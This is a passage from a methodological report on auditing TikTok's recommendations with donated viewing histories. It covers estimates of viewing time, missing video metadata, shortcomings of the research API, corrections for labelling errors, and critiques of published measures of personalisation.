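| YouTube | 26% | 15% |

Donors who deleted data were younger on average (31) than those who did not (38). The study found no significant difference in gender, education or political position, but so few people deleted data that it could have missed a moderate one. Those who deleted data were also mostly first-time donors. About a fifth of people who first donated in the second round deleted something, while only three people did so in both rounds. Experienced donors may have come to trust the study, or more cautious donors may have dropped out.

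Deletion therefore has little direct effect on the viewing history in a TikTok audit. But donors do remove searches and followed accounts, which researchers use to work out where a view came from. If a donor deletes half their searches, some videos they found by searching will look like recommendations.

### Estimating viewing time from the gaps

Because TikTok's history gives only the start of each view, researchers assume that a view lasted until the next one began. This works while someone is swiping steadily, but the last video before bed would appear to last all night. Zannettou and colleagues separated viewing from breaks with a method that Aaron Halfaker and colleagues had developed for dividing online activity into sessions. It treats the gaps as a mixture of two groups, each with its own bell-shaped distribution:

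f(x) = π f₁(x) + (1 − π) f₂(x)

Here x is the length of a gap, or its logarithm. f₁ describes gaps during which the user was watching, f₂ describes breaks, and π is the share of gaps in the first group. A computer finds the two curves that best fit the data. The cut-off is the length at which a gap is equally likely to belong to either group. For these donors it was 105 seconds, and 98.5% of gaps were no longer than that.

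Any longer gap marks the end of a session. The viewing time of the last video in each session is unknown, because the log doesn't record when the user stopped watching it. The invented log below shows how this affects five views.

| Start | Video length | Gap to next view | What the user did | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00:00 | 20 s | 12 s | Watched 12 s | 12 s, not finished |
| 20:00:12 | 30 s | 3 s | Skipped after 3 s | 3 s, not finished |
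| 20:00:15 | 15 s | 75 s | Watched 5 s, then answered the door | 75 s, finished |
| 20:01:30 | 40 s | 4,110 s | Watched all 40 s, then closed the app | Unknown |
| 21:10:00 | 25 s | None | Watched 10 s, then closed the app | Unknown |

The user finished one of the five videos (20%), but the method gives one of three (33%) and counts the wrong video as finished. The pause at the door looks like five viewings of a 15-second video, and the video the user did finish is excluded because it was the last in its session. Estimated viewing time is 90 seconds, while the actual time was 70 seconds.

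In its analysis of interests over time, the Illinois study instead discarded any view that lasted more than three times the length of the video. This rule removes the pause at the door, since 75 seconds is more than three times the video's 15 seconds, but it also removes the view of someone who really watched a 12-second video four times. Neither rule catches short distractions. A person who looks away from a 15-second video for 20 seconds will still count as having finished it.

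Errors in the start times also make estimates of viewing time less accurate. In the scripted test by Karnam and colleagues, TikTok's timestamps differed from the browser's record by up to five seconds. A constant difference would cancel out when researchers subtract one start time from the next. If the difference varied from view to view, a gap could be wrong by as much as ten seconds, and a five-second view of a 12-second video could appear complete. Missing impressions cause a similar error, because the time spent on an unlogged video is added to the video before it.

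### What the estimates showed in 2020 to 2022

Using the 105-second cut-off, Zannettou and colleagues found that participants watched 45% of videos to the end and left 40% before the halfway point. Seventy percent of participants finished between 30% and 50% of their videos, and nobody finished more than 65%. The median participant spent 27 minutes a day on TikTok. A quarter spent less than 14 minutes, and another quarter spent 48 minutes or more.

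These figures depend on the researchers' definitions. If "finished" meant reaching the halfway point, the share would be 60% instead of 45%. The trend depends less on the definition, because the share stayed stable over a user's first 120 days when the researchers tried thresholds between 50% and 90% of a video's length.

They describe their estimates of time spent as lower bounds because they left out the last video of every session. But pauses shorter than 105 seconds are counted as viewing time, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The cut-off also undercounts time spent on long videos. Someone who watches a three-minute video to the end leaves a gap of 180 seconds, which is counted as a break. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by keeping any gap shorter than the video itself. This applied to only 0.14% of their views, so the correction made little difference to their totals,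 though it could matter in a study of long videos.

### What newer logs show

Yang and colleagues applied the same mixture model to 4.2 million views from 107 donors, mostly in the United States, and obtained a cut-off of 181 seconds. A two-minute pause therefore counts as viewing, though it would have ended the session under the earlier cut-off. On an average day, their donors finished about 30% of the videos they saw, compared with the earlier figure of 45%.

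Longer videos explain the drop more plausibly than the higher cut-off, which should raise the share because it admits more long gaps, most of which count as finished videos. In the data from Zannettou and colleagues, about a quarter of the videos from accounts that participants didn't follow lasted more than 30 seconds. *SILC*, which used the same 100 donors as the Illinois study, found that a quarter lasted 60 seconds or more. People may watch for as many seconds as before and still finish fewer videos. The panels also came from different countries, and Yang and colleagues averaged each person's daily shares, while the 45% figure pools all views. The two figures are therefore weak evidence that TikTok users have become less attentive.

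Similar problems affect comparisons of the number of videos per day, which looks much higher in newer logs. The Illinois donors, who sent their histories between November 2023 and September 2024, averaged 332 videos a day, while the median in Zannettou and colleagues' data was 90. An average gives more weight to heavy users than a median does. The Illinois donors were also young, with 60% aged 18 to 24, and had to have at least 1,000 videos in their history.

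The figure of 332 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Illinois data unless it excludes days without viewing or counts repeat views. The average history contained about 39,000 different videos and covered at least 170 days, which gives at most 230 different videos per calendar day. The 107 donors in the study by Yang and colleagues averaged about 39,500 views each, or 220 a day if spread over the full 180 days. These logs suggest that several hundred impressions a day is normal for active users, but they can't show how much viewing has grown since 2022.

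Newer packages still don't record how long a user watched each video. *SILC* lists "watch length" among the contents of the donated histories, but *Counting How the Seconds Count*, by the same team, prints sample entries that contain only a date and a link, and says the researchers inferred the viewing time. TikTok's own field list matches these entries. Karnam and colleagues also found that none of the three platforms included daily time spent in the package, even though their apps show it to users.

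TikTok's "Activity Summary" includes the total number of videos that the user watched to the end. Researchers could compare this total with the number they estimate from the gaps between timestamps in each donor's viewing log, provided that both cover the same period. If the estimate is 12,000 finished videos and TikTok counted 8,000, pauses have probably inflated the estimate, or TikTok defines a finished video more strictly.

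## Missing metadata and errors in labelling videos

A complete TikTok viewing history contains only times and links. To learn what a donor watched, researchers have to look up every video, often months after the donor saw it, and decide what it is about. Some videos will have disappeared by then, and some labels will be wrong. Either problem can cause an error larger than the figure being measured, especially in audits of rare content such as calls for violence.

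### From a link to a topic label

To enrich the data, researchers first extract the long number in each link, which is TikTok's identifier for the video. After removing duplicates, they use these identifiers to collect metadata in one of two ways. They can scrape TikTok with a program that opens each video's public web page and copies the data in it. Or they can use TikTok's Research API, an interface launched in 2023 that lets approved researchers request data on public videos and accounts.

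In early 2022, Zannettou and colleagues spent eight weeks scraping data on their 4.9 million videos with an unofficial tool that controls a web browser. The tool collected each video's posting time, caption, creator, length, and numbers of views, comments and shares. The research interface accepts 1,000 requests a day, each for up to 100 videos, so collecting data on the same videos through it would take about seven weeks if every request worked.

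Apart from the caption and hashtags, these metadata contain little information about a video's content. Researchers who need more download the video and transcribe its soundtrack with speech recognition. They then assign a topic using a list of keywords, a trained classifier or a language model that can process pictures and sound. They can't download a deleted video or transcribe one that has only music, so they lose some evidence at each step.

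### Which videos disappear

Zannettou and colleagues recovered metadata for 4,122,038 of 4,938,805 distinct videos (83.4%), and for at least 70% of each donor's videos. Some of the donated views dated from 2020, and older videos have had more time to disappear.

This loss is harmful mainly because it is not random. TikTok removes videos that break its rules, and these are often the ones auditors are looking for. Creators also delete videos they regret or no longer need.

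In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared how many political and non-political TikTok videos stayed online. Their sock puppet account, which interacted mainly with political content, scrolled the For You feed between 8 January and 25 February 2025, around the German election. Their software saved each video's data as it arrived, so they had a record of videos that later went offline. On 4 March, 79% of the non-political videos were still online, but only 54% of the political ones.

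At those rates, a feed in which 10% of videos were political would appear only 7% political a few weeks later. Many of the videos that disappeared were popular. Depending on the date of the check, 32% to 42% of them had passed 100,000 plays.

The gap is large, but it comes from one account during one campaign. The published percentages imply that only about a tenth of the videos were political, so the 54% is based on a small group. TikTok also gives no reason when a video disappears. Moderators may have removed many of the political videos, but parties and supporters may also have deleted campaign material after the election.

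### How much the missing videos could change a result

Researchers can calculate how far missing videos could move a result. If r is the share of videos they recovered, h the harmful share among those, and m the unknown harmful share among the missing ones, then:

true share = r × h + (1 − r) × m

In the collection by Zannettou and colleagues, the share of videos recovered, r, was about 0.835. Suppose that 2% of the recovered videos were harmful. The share among all videos would then be 1.7% if none of the missing videos were harmful and 18.2% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but without further evidence the data can't rule out anything in between.

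Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how much more often harmful videos disappear. If missing videos were five times as likely to be harmful as recovered ones, m would be 10% and the true share 3.3%. Bekavac and Mayer's figures imply that missing videos were about three times as likely to be political as surviving ones, and applying that ratio to harmful videos would give a true share of 2.7%. Videos that break TikTok's rules probably disappear at a higher rate than political videos in general, so an audit of harmful content should also try larger ratios.

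These bounds apply to the share of distinct videos, while most audits report a share of views. The two can differ considerably because a single viral video can account for many views. The 347 donors viewed their 4.9 million videos 9.2 million times. If each of the 816,767 missing videos appeared only once in the logs, they would account for 8.9% of views, and the upper bound on the harmful share of views would be 10.7%. If the missing videos were viewed as often as the others on average, they would account for 16.5% of views, and the upper bound would again be 18.2%.

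The links to missing videos remain in the logs, so researchers can count the views lost for each donor and each month. They can also estimate how long donors stayed on the missing videos, but without a video's length they can't tell whether anyone finished it.

The median donor in this study had metadata for 90% of their videos, compared with 83.4% for the whole collection. The per-donor figure may be higher because popular videos that survived would count once for every donor who saw them, and because donors with long histories contributed many older videos to the pool.

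### View counts from the wrong day

Even when a video is still online, some of its metadata will have changed. Its length and posting time stay the same, so researchers can work out how old the video was when the donor saw it. But the view count is from the day the metadata was collected, which in the study by Zannettou and colleagues could be more than a year after the donor watched the video.

That study found that videos from accounts participants didn't follow had many more views than those from accounts they did follow. The researchers suggested that this popularity might explain why participants more often watched such videos to the end, but the videos may have gained some of those views after participants saw them.

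Researchers can shorten the delay between viewing and look-up by asking donors for new files every few weeks and starting the look-up as soon as a donation arrives. They can also repeat the look-up to see how quickly each count grows. These steps do not prevent all losses. Bekavac and Mayer found that nearly 18% of the videos shown to their account were already unavailable on 17 February, less than six weeks after the first was shown.

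Researchers who use TikTok's interface can also look up a video too early. TikTok says that new videos take up to 48 hours to appear there, but Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found high failure rates for up to 72 hours. The interface's view counts can be up to ten days out of date. A video that goes viral and disappears within two days may never appear in the interface.

Recording software avoids both problems by saving the metadata when the video appears on screen. Bekavac and Mayer's software also saved fields that TikTok's and Instagram's research interfaces leave out. The names of some fields suggest that they concern content warnings, fact-checks or limits on a video's distribution, although neither company documents them. Such fields could help an auditor distinguish videos that viewers ignored from videos that the platform restricted.

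Saving metadata early only helps if researchers are allowed to keep it. TikTok's terms require users of the research interface to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available. A team that follows this rule will lose its data on removed videos even if it looked them up in time. The terms also prohibit combining the interface's data with outside information about individual users. A donated log counts as such information, so researchers should clear this use with TikTok before they promise donors an analysis.

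### Tests of TikTok's research interface

In 2025 Entrena-Serrano and colleagues tried to look up about 260,000 videos from donated histories through TikTok's interface. At first it returned nothing for 70,239 of them (27%), without explanation, so researchers relying on it alone might have concluded that all these videos were gone. The team scraped TikTok to check and found that only about 36% of the missing videos were deleted or private, while nearly all the others were still public.

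Part of the problem came from requesting videos in batches. If a batch of 100 included a video that was no longer public, the interface sometimes left out public videos in the same batch. The team recovered 18% of the missing videos by trying again in new batches and then one at a time. Under the daily limit, checking the last 32,000 videos twice with single requests would have taken about 64 days.

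After these attempts, one in eight of the original videos was public but still unavailable through the interface. Some came from creators registered in Canada, whose videos are excluded according to TikTok's documentation. Almost 10,000 were advertisements. TikTok's own videos were also missing, including its chief executive's response to the American bill to ban the app, which had more than 30 million views. The researchers also found 163 accounts that each had at least five videos in the donated data, all of them unavailable through the interface. Ninety of these accounts listed Canada as their region. The researchers could not explain why about a fifth of the 70,239 missing videos were unavailable.

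The interface returns the same empty result for an advertisement, a Canadian comedian's video and a video that TikTok removed for inciting violence. Researchers should therefore scrape at least a sample of the videos with empty results before treating them as removed.

Bekavac and Mayer could retrieve about 75% of the videos in their TikTok account's feed through the interface. Only 77% were still online when their queries began in early March, so deletion may explain why most of the rest were missing. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found a much larger gap between the videos that were public and those available through the interface. Researchers can't apply either result to a new study, because the gap depends on how many advertisements, Canadian videos and failed batches the study has.

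Metadata from the interface may also be inaccurate. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, compared it with data they collected by hand on videos by British and American comedians. View counts from the interface were about 15% lower, comment counts 23% higher and share counts two and a half times as high. Like counts did not differ significantly.

Bai and Gu collected data by hand between April and July 2023 and used the interface in April 2024. The videos could have gained comments and shares in the meantime, so the higher counts may be correct. But views also accumulate, so a later count should not be lower, which makes the view counts better evidence of a fault. That fault may since have been fixed, as Entrena-Serrano and colleagues report that TikTok appeared to fix known problems with accuracy and completeness in September 2024.

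In their comparison, the interface returned 7,884 videos by 14 creators and the manual search found 6,373, but one creator accounts for the whole difference. For the other 13, the interface returned fewer videos than the manual search (5,538 against about 5,900).

### Searching for what people posted

Some audits, such as a test of whether TikTok favours one party, also require data on which videos were available to recommend. To get this data, researchers have to search by hashtag or keyword, and the results depend heavily on the tool they use.

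Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026, *WhichTok?*) ran the same searches in August 2025 through TikTok's interface and Apify, a commercial scraping service. They searched for "news", "fyp", "trump" and "vaccine", requesting 50,000 videos each time. For hashtags, the interface returned 74% of the requested number and Apify returned 2%. The two sets had no videos in common.

The lack of overlap is not very surprising, because two small samples from a pool as large as TikTok's would rarely share videos even if both were fair. The samples are also drawn differently. By default, the interface works backwards from the newest videos, and 50,000 recent videos can cover a very short period, which was six minutes in one search for "fyp". Apify copies what TikTok's website shows an anonymous visitor, which is a small selection spread over several years.

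The difference in popularity is more serious for an audit, because Apify's videos had far more views, likes, comments and shares. If researchers used them to represent everything people had posted, ordinary videos would be almost absent, and TikTok might appear to promote obscure content just because its feeds contained some. If they used the interface's default search, the comparison might cover only the few minutes before the search.

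The interface can also return results in random order, but TikTok's official software for using it stopped after the first page. Jeon and colleagues obtained only about a tenth of the results they requested. They could get wider coverage by dividing the period into months, but could not check whether the results were random. Researchers should at least divide their searches into short, equal periods and report every setting and every failed search.

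### An archive of 4.5 billion scraped videos

A much larger source is now available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. *TikTok Videos*, posted by the account kuben-developer, describes a collection of metadata on 4.5 billion videos. The developer scraped it over about three weeks through the private interface that TikTok's Android app uses, without logging in.

Each entry has the video's identifier, posting time, caption, length, sound, and counts of views, likes, comments, shares and saves. It also shows whether TikTok marked the video as sponsored. An auditor could match donated links to this archive on a local computer, without sending TikTok a list of the videos that donors watched. This would identify many advertisements and recover details of some videos that had disappeared since the scrape.

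The archive is still incomplete. It contains 27 of the 32 parts of the developer's collection, which itself did not cover all of TikTok. A code computed from each creator's identity determines which part they fall into, so leaving out five parts should remove creators at random. But the original scrape may not have reached creators at random. The counts come from different days, and the developer warns that TikTok's country and language labels are often wrong.

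To protect creators, the developer left out their names and account numbers, so auditors cannot check whether a donor followed a video's creator. The omission protects creators less than it seems to, because anyone can turn a video's identifier back into a link to its page, which names the creator. The archive also lists the account numbers of people whom creators tagged.

According to the developer, the scraping broke TikTok's terms of service, and the data are personal data under the GDPR even though people posted them publicly. A European university that downloads the archive takes on its own legal duties towards millions of people who don't know about the study. People can ask on the archive's page to have their entries removed, but this doesn't remove them from existing copies. At least one other user has already published a duplicate (sk7725, *tv4b*). Someone who deletes a video from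 TikTok may therefore be unable to remove its caption from every copy of the archive.

A team approved for a narrow use of the archive, such as looking up only the identifiers in its donors' logs, could defend that use more easily than a general analysis. It would still have to explain why it needed data that was collected against the platform's rules and without the creators' consent.

### How labels go wrong

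Once researchers have the metadata, hashtags are the easiest way to label a video. The German election study counted political videos this way. However, *Counting How the Seconds Count* points out that creators often omit hashtags, misspell them or add misleading ones. It gives the example of two videos tagged #reddye, one about dyeing hair and the other about food colouring. A search for hashtags about food safety could wrongly include the hair video and would miss any relevant video without a hashtag.

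Searching transcripts for keywords can identify topics that the caption doesn't mention. It misses anything shown only in pictures or on-screen text, such as footage of a burning car set to music. It also doesn't distinguish a call for violence from a news report that quotes one.

Bai and Gu received transcripts from TikTok's research interface for only about 10% of videos. Three of the 14 creators had none. American men had the most transcripts, while British women had the highest rate, at 16%. One woman's videos accounted for 136 of the British women's 149 transcripts, so the difference probably reflects individual creators more than gender or nationality. Searching only these transcripts would miss most videos on a topic, even with a perfect keyword list, so researchers should transcribe the soundtracks themselves.

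Language models that process video can combine speech, pictures and text. *Counting How the Seconds Count* used Video-LLaMA, an early model of this kind, to turn each video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for videos with similar content. It then grouped the videos by their embeddings and checked with users that the groups matched how people saw the content. This method placed the two #reddye videos near different videos.

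The embeddings also helped predict, with 70% accuracy, whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video. This figure doesn't measure how accurately the model labels topics, since people skip videos for many reasons other than topic. Current models are much more capable than Video-LLaMA, but a high score on a general video test wouldn't show how often they mislabel the videos in a particular audit. A model may recognise football almost perfectly but often mislabel sarcastic political videos in a regional dialect. Researchers therefore have to label a sample of the videos by hand, using the audit's definitions, and compare the model's labels with theirs.

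### Correcting for labelling errors

The comparison gives the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of videos in a category that it finds, and its specificity, which is the share of other videos that it correctly leaves out. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 videos are harmful and the classifier has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
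| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The study observes a harmful share of 2.8%, almost three times the true figure, and 71% of the flagged videos are harmless. The classifier makes a mistake on only 2% of harmless videos, but there are 99 times as many of those as harmful ones. If researchers know both rates, they can recover the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

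Here, (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 0.01, or 1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For rare content, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99% instead of 98%, the same observed share would imply that 2.3% of videos were harmful. If it were 97%, the formula would give a negative number. With a hand-labelled sample of 500 harmless videos, a specificity of 98% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish these cases. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 19,000 videos.

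It usually takes less work to have people check the flagged videos. In the example, they would check 278 videos and keep the 80 that were harmful, leaving only the 20 missed videos as errors. To estimate how many harmful videos were missed, researchers could check a sample of unflagged videos, preferably with extra ones that the classifier nearly flagged, and weight the sample to account for the extras.

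Labelling errors also distort comparisons between groups. With the same classifier, two groups whose true shares were 1% and 3% would appear to have 2.8% and 4.3%, reducing the ratio between them from 3 to about 1.5. If the classifier works less well in one group's language, it can also make groups with the same true share appear to differ. For example, if the specificity were 98% for one group and 96% for the other, a true share of 1% in both would appear as 2.8% and 4.8%. Researchers should therefore measure the error rates separately for each language or group they compare.

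The correction applies only to videos that the classifier labelled, so researchers should make it before allowing for missing videos. If the corrected share is 1% and 16.5% of the videos are missing, the true share for the whole collection lies between 0.8% and 17.4%, and a better classifier can't narrow that range.

False positives matter less to the conclusion when the observed share is very low. *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* reports that explicit calls for violence made up 0.27% of the 4.5 million comments in the French protest study. Even if all these labels were wrong, the finding that such calls were rare among the collected comments would stand. Missed calls are the greater risk, because if the labelling caught only half of them, the true share could be up to 0.54%. It would be higher still if TikTok had removed many calls before the researchers collected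 the comments.

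## Measuring how personalised a feed is

With labelled videos, researchers can try to estimate how much of a feed TikTok chose for one person. Viewing logs don't show which videos were chosen this way. TikTok does give users reasons for showing a video, such as that they liked similar ones, but Jeon and colleagues cite an audit which concluded that these explanations are often unrelated to what the user had done. Researchers therefore have to infer personalisation from patterns in the feeds, and some of these patterns can arise without it.

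### Exploit and explore labels

Vombatkere and colleagues developed the most detailed method for measuring personalisation in donated logs. They label a video "exploit" if TikTok recommended it based on interests it had already inferred, and "explore" if TikTok was testing whether the user might like something new.

Since nobody outside TikTok knows why it picked a video, the method looks for links to earlier videos in the same log. A video counts as exploit if it meets at least one of these conditions:

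- It has the same creator as any of the previous 50 videos.
- It shares a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user liked or watched to the end.
- It shares a hashtag with any earlier video that the user saved as a favourite.
- It shares a hashtag with any earlier video whose creator the user followed.

All other videos count as explore. The paper lists seven conditions because it separates liked videos from finished ones and adds two conditions about the creators of such videos. Those two never change a label, since the condition about recent creators already covers them. The paper is inconsistent about follows. Its list of conditions requires a shared hashtag, but its explanation requires only that the user already follow the video's creator.

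The researchers selected these conditions from 12 candidates. They calculated how often each condition applied in real feeds and in shuffled ones, and kept the combination with the best ratio between the two. This procedure favours conditions that distinguish real feeds from shuffled ones, even for reasons unrelated to the user's interests.

Before matching hashtags, the researchers removed those that creators add to almost everything, such as #fyp and #viral. They also merged related ones, so that #bieber, #belieber and #bieberforever counted as one topic.

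The table applies the method to an invented feed of six videos.

| Video | Creator | Hashtag | What the user did | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | #baking | Watched to the end | Explore | Nothing came before it |
| 2 | Ben | #football | Skipped | Explore | No match |
| 3 | Cem | #baking | Skipped | Exploit | Shares a hashtag with video 1, which the user finished |
| 4 | Dia | #football | Liked | Explore | Matches only video 2, which the user skipped |
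| 5 | Ben | #travel | Skipped | Exploit | Same creator as video 2 |
| 6 | Eva | #football | Watched to the end | Exploit | Shares a hashtag with video 4, which the user liked |

Video 5 counts as exploit even though the user had skipped Ben's only other video and showed no interest in this one. The condition about recent creators doesn't require any sign that the user likes the creator.

The exploit fraction is the share of videos in a window that are exploit videos, which is 3 out of 6 here. The study used a window of 50 videos and averaged the fraction across users at each position in the feed. The fraction starts low in every log, partly because the first few videos have few earlier videos to match.

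### The personalisation score

The study also gave each video a personalisation score:

score = 1 − k/m

A video's score is 1 − k/m, where m is the number of users and k is the number of other users' feeds in which the video would get the same label at the same position. If video 6 would also count as exploit in 44 of 220 feeds, its score is 1 − 44/220 = 0.8. A high score is supposed to mean that the video suits this user better than it suits most other users.

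Exploit videos scored 0.83 on average and explore videos 0.08. The researchers took this as confirmation that the exploit videos were personalised, but chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If every video had a 20% chance of matching any given feed, a video labelled exploit in one feed would get the same label in about 20% of the others and score 0.8, while one labelled explore would get the same label in about 80% and score 0.2.

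The averages also imply that exploit videos would match 17% of other people's feeds, compared with 8% for explore videos. One likely reason for the difference is that some videos have more hashtags, or more common ones. In the study, exploit videos with many hashtags tended to have lower scores.

### Shuffled feeds and bots

Of the 347 donors, 220 had at least 1,000 videos in their logs, and the study used the first 1,000 from each. It describes these as the first thousand videos of a user's time on TikTok. However, each log goes back only as far as the file TikTok provided, so some donors may have started using the app much earlier.

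To make the shuffled baseline, the researchers randomly redistributed the videos at each position in the 220 feeds among the users. For example, each user's 500th video became a random user's 500th. They repeated this several times and averaged the results.

For the other baseline, they ran five bots on TikTok's website between 28 December 2022 and 17 January 2023. The bots behaved as follows:

| Bot | Videos watched to the end | Chance of liking a video | Chance of following its creator |
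|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | All | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Half | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | All | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Half | 50% | 50% |

In the real feeds, slightly more than 50% of videos were labelled exploit, and the share was fairly stable after the first 100 videos. The share averaged 31% for the bots and 20% for the shuffled feeds. The researchers' estimate of 30% to 50% comes from these figures. The upper figure includes every video labelled exploit, and the lower one appears to subtract the 20% found in the shuffled feeds.

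The 31% is hard to interpret because it depends on how the researchers programmed the bots. Bot 1 never liked, finished or followed anything, so a video in its feed could count as exploit only if a creator appeared twice within the window. Bots 2 and 4 finished every video, while a typical donor finished fewer than half, so these bots had more finished videos to match. The bots also ran at least ten months after the last donated view, and TikTok's recommender or its supply of videos may have changed in that time.

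### Testing the 30% to 50% claim

Subtracting 20 from 50 corrects too much for chance, because a video that TikTok personalised can't also be a false match. Let e be the true share of personalised videos, and suppose that the method detects all of them. The remaining share, 1 − e, matches by chance 20% of the time:

e + (1 − e) × 0.2 = 0.5

This gives e = 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%, which is within the published range. However, the calculation assumes that chance matches are equally common in all feeds and that every personalised video shares a creator or hashtag with the right earlier video.

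The assumption that the method detects every personalised video is doubtful. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* rejected hashtag matching because many videos have no hashtags and some creators use coded ones to avoid suppression. TikTok may also recommend a video because of its sound or images, or because similar users enjoyed it. Vombatkere and colleagues acknowledge that their method may sometimes give only a lower bound. If it detected 80% of personalised videos instead of all of them, the equation would become 0.8e + (1 − e) × 0.2 = 0.5, and e would rise to 50%.

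Hashtags can also create matches between unrelated videos. Shuffling measures how often this happens between strangers' videos, but it may happen more often within one person's feed, where the videos are more likely to share a country, a language and a date.

### Region, language and date

Zannettou and colleagues' donors lived mostly in Africa and in North or Central America. A donor in Kenya, for example, would see many Kenyan creators and hashtags, so the videos in that feed would often match each other. Shuffling videos between donors would mix them with videos from other countries and break those matches. The real feed would therefore look more personalised than the shuffled one even if TikTok showed everyone in Kenya the same videos.

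Feeds can differ by location even when the platform has no information about a user's interests. For *Mapping Platform-Mediated Proximities With the TikTok Global Observatory*, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2026) collected the videos that TikTok's website loads for visitors who haven't logged in. They did this four times a day through internet connections in 197 countries and territories. Over nine weeks from December 2022, 69% of the videos appeared in only one country, and 52 appeared in more than 100.

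Each request returned only about eight videos, so some probably appeared in a single country by chance. But chance can't easily explain why neighbouring countries had so much in common. Ethiopia and Eritrea had the most similar feeds, and the videos they shared made up 58% of the smaller country's recommendations. The United States was among the 20 countries whose recommendations had least in common with the rest of the world.

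Shuffling by position also mixes dates, because one donor's 500th video could be more than a year older than another's. A hashtag that was popular for a single week would produce many matches in a real feed from that week but few after shuffling.

Researchers could separate these effects by shuffling videos only among users in the same region, then also matching on language, and finally on date. Each restriction would probably raise the share of chance matches, and the increase would show how much of the original gap that factor explained. If the share rose from 20% to 35%, for example, the estimate of personalised videos would fall from 37.5% to 23%. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the two unknowns. The 35% is invented, while the other chance rates come from the study's baselines.

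| Share that would match by chance | Method detects all personalised videos | Method detects 80% | Method detects 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (shuffled feeds) | 37.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 31% (bots) | 28% | 39% | 66% |
| 35% (invented) | 23% | 33% | 60% |

Better baselines could lower the published estimate of 30% to 50% and better detection could raise it, so the range isn't a margin of error.

With 220 donors, shuffling videos only within the same region, language and week would often leave too few people to swap them. Researchers also need to say whether they count localisation as personalisation. Localisation depends on who the user is, if that includes where they live. But the study claims that TikTok exploited individual users' interests, and a video it shows to everyone in Kenya isn't evidence of that.

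### Why the effect of likes and follows is partly circular

Vombatkere and colleagues also asked which kinds of behaviour drive personalisation. They compared 40 users in the top quarter by exploit fraction with 40 in the bottom quarter.

| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average exploit fraction | 31% | 74% |
| Videos the user liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from followed creators | 2% | 30% |
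| Average share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |

The researchers concluded that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation. But likes and follows also help define an exploit video, so the two groups would differ even if TikTok ignored both. In a window of 50 videos, a user who likes 14% of them has about seven liked videos, whereas a user who likes 3% has one or two. If any two videos have a 2% chance of sharing a hashtag, a new video in a random feed would match at least one liked video about 13% of the time for the first user and about 3% of the time for the second. The first user's feed would therefore look more personalised even if TikTok treated both users alike.

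The researchers expected the groups to differ because, as they acknowledge, some of these factors influence the exploit fraction. They still use the differences to rank the factors. They also grade each factor's impact by its p-value, which measures how surprising a difference would be if the groups were the same. A small but consistent difference can produce a small p-value, so the p-value doesn't measure how strongly a factor affects the feed.

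The researchers note that their result agrees with an earlier bot study, but that agreement doesn't make their own comparison less circular. A fairer test would give each user a separate baseline, which researchers could build by keeping the positions of the user's likes, follows and finished videos and replacing the videos with others from the same region and week. Someone who likes many videos would then have a higher baseline, and only matches above it would count. Even this test couldn't show whether the likes caused the extra matches.

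### Grouping videos by their content

*Counting How the Seconds Count*, published at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, analyses the videos themselves instead of their hashtags. The University of Illinois researchers obtained usable content for 2.65 million of the 3.9 million distinct videos in 100 donated histories. They reduced each video's embedding to 100 numbers and used a clustering program to sort the videos into 100 groups. One group contained people talking to the camera while cooking, another pets, and another street interviews. Twelve groups had no clear topic, including one that combined couples with the game Minecraft.

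To check the groups, the researchers showed 22 people two sets of videos at a time, one from a single group and one from different groups. Participants identified the videos in the single-group set as more similar to each other 84.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The groups evidently reflect similarities that people notice, though most participants were students at one university.

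On an average day, a donor's feed included videos from about 52 groups, but the donor spent roughly half their viewing time on five of them. About four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, the median donor spent 21% of their viewing time on their top five groups. The researchers concluded that TikTok concentrates on a few topics each day and rotates them, which produces variety in the long run.

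Without a shuffled baseline, it is hard to tell rotation from random variation. If someone's top five groups were picked at random from the 100 each day, an average of 4.75 would be new the next day, compared with the 3.96 the study found. A few long videos can also push a group into the top five for one day, so a feed with a stable mix of topics could appear to rotate.

The study also concluded that recommendations become more individual over time, because the videos in donors' feeds had fewer and fewer likes while viewing time increased. It didn't compare users with each other to test this. The like counts also date from when they were looked up, so the oldest videos had had the longest to collect likes. This could produce the same decline even if the feed hadn't changed.

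The researchers also used the embeddings to compare the videos shown before and after a like or share. On their scale of how much videos differ in content, two gaming videos were 28 units apart, and a gaming video and a concert video were about 57 apart. The ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 units further from the liked video than the ten before it. With 100 videos on each side, the difference was only 0.35. The pattern was the same for shares. The researchers took this as evidence that TikTok doesn't immediately show more of what a user has just liked. They also suggested that a run of similar videos may prompt the like, which would make the earlier videos unusually close to the liked one.

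In the study, 68 participants also completed two browsing sessions, and in one of them the researchers secretly removed 5% or 30% of the videos at random. Among the 34 online participants whose feeds lost 30%, the average engagement rating fell from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7. The 21 whose feeds lost 5% gave both sessions similar ratings. Random removal shouldn't change the average mix of topics, so this result suggests that the order or spacing of videos matters, but it doesn't measure how personalised the videos were.

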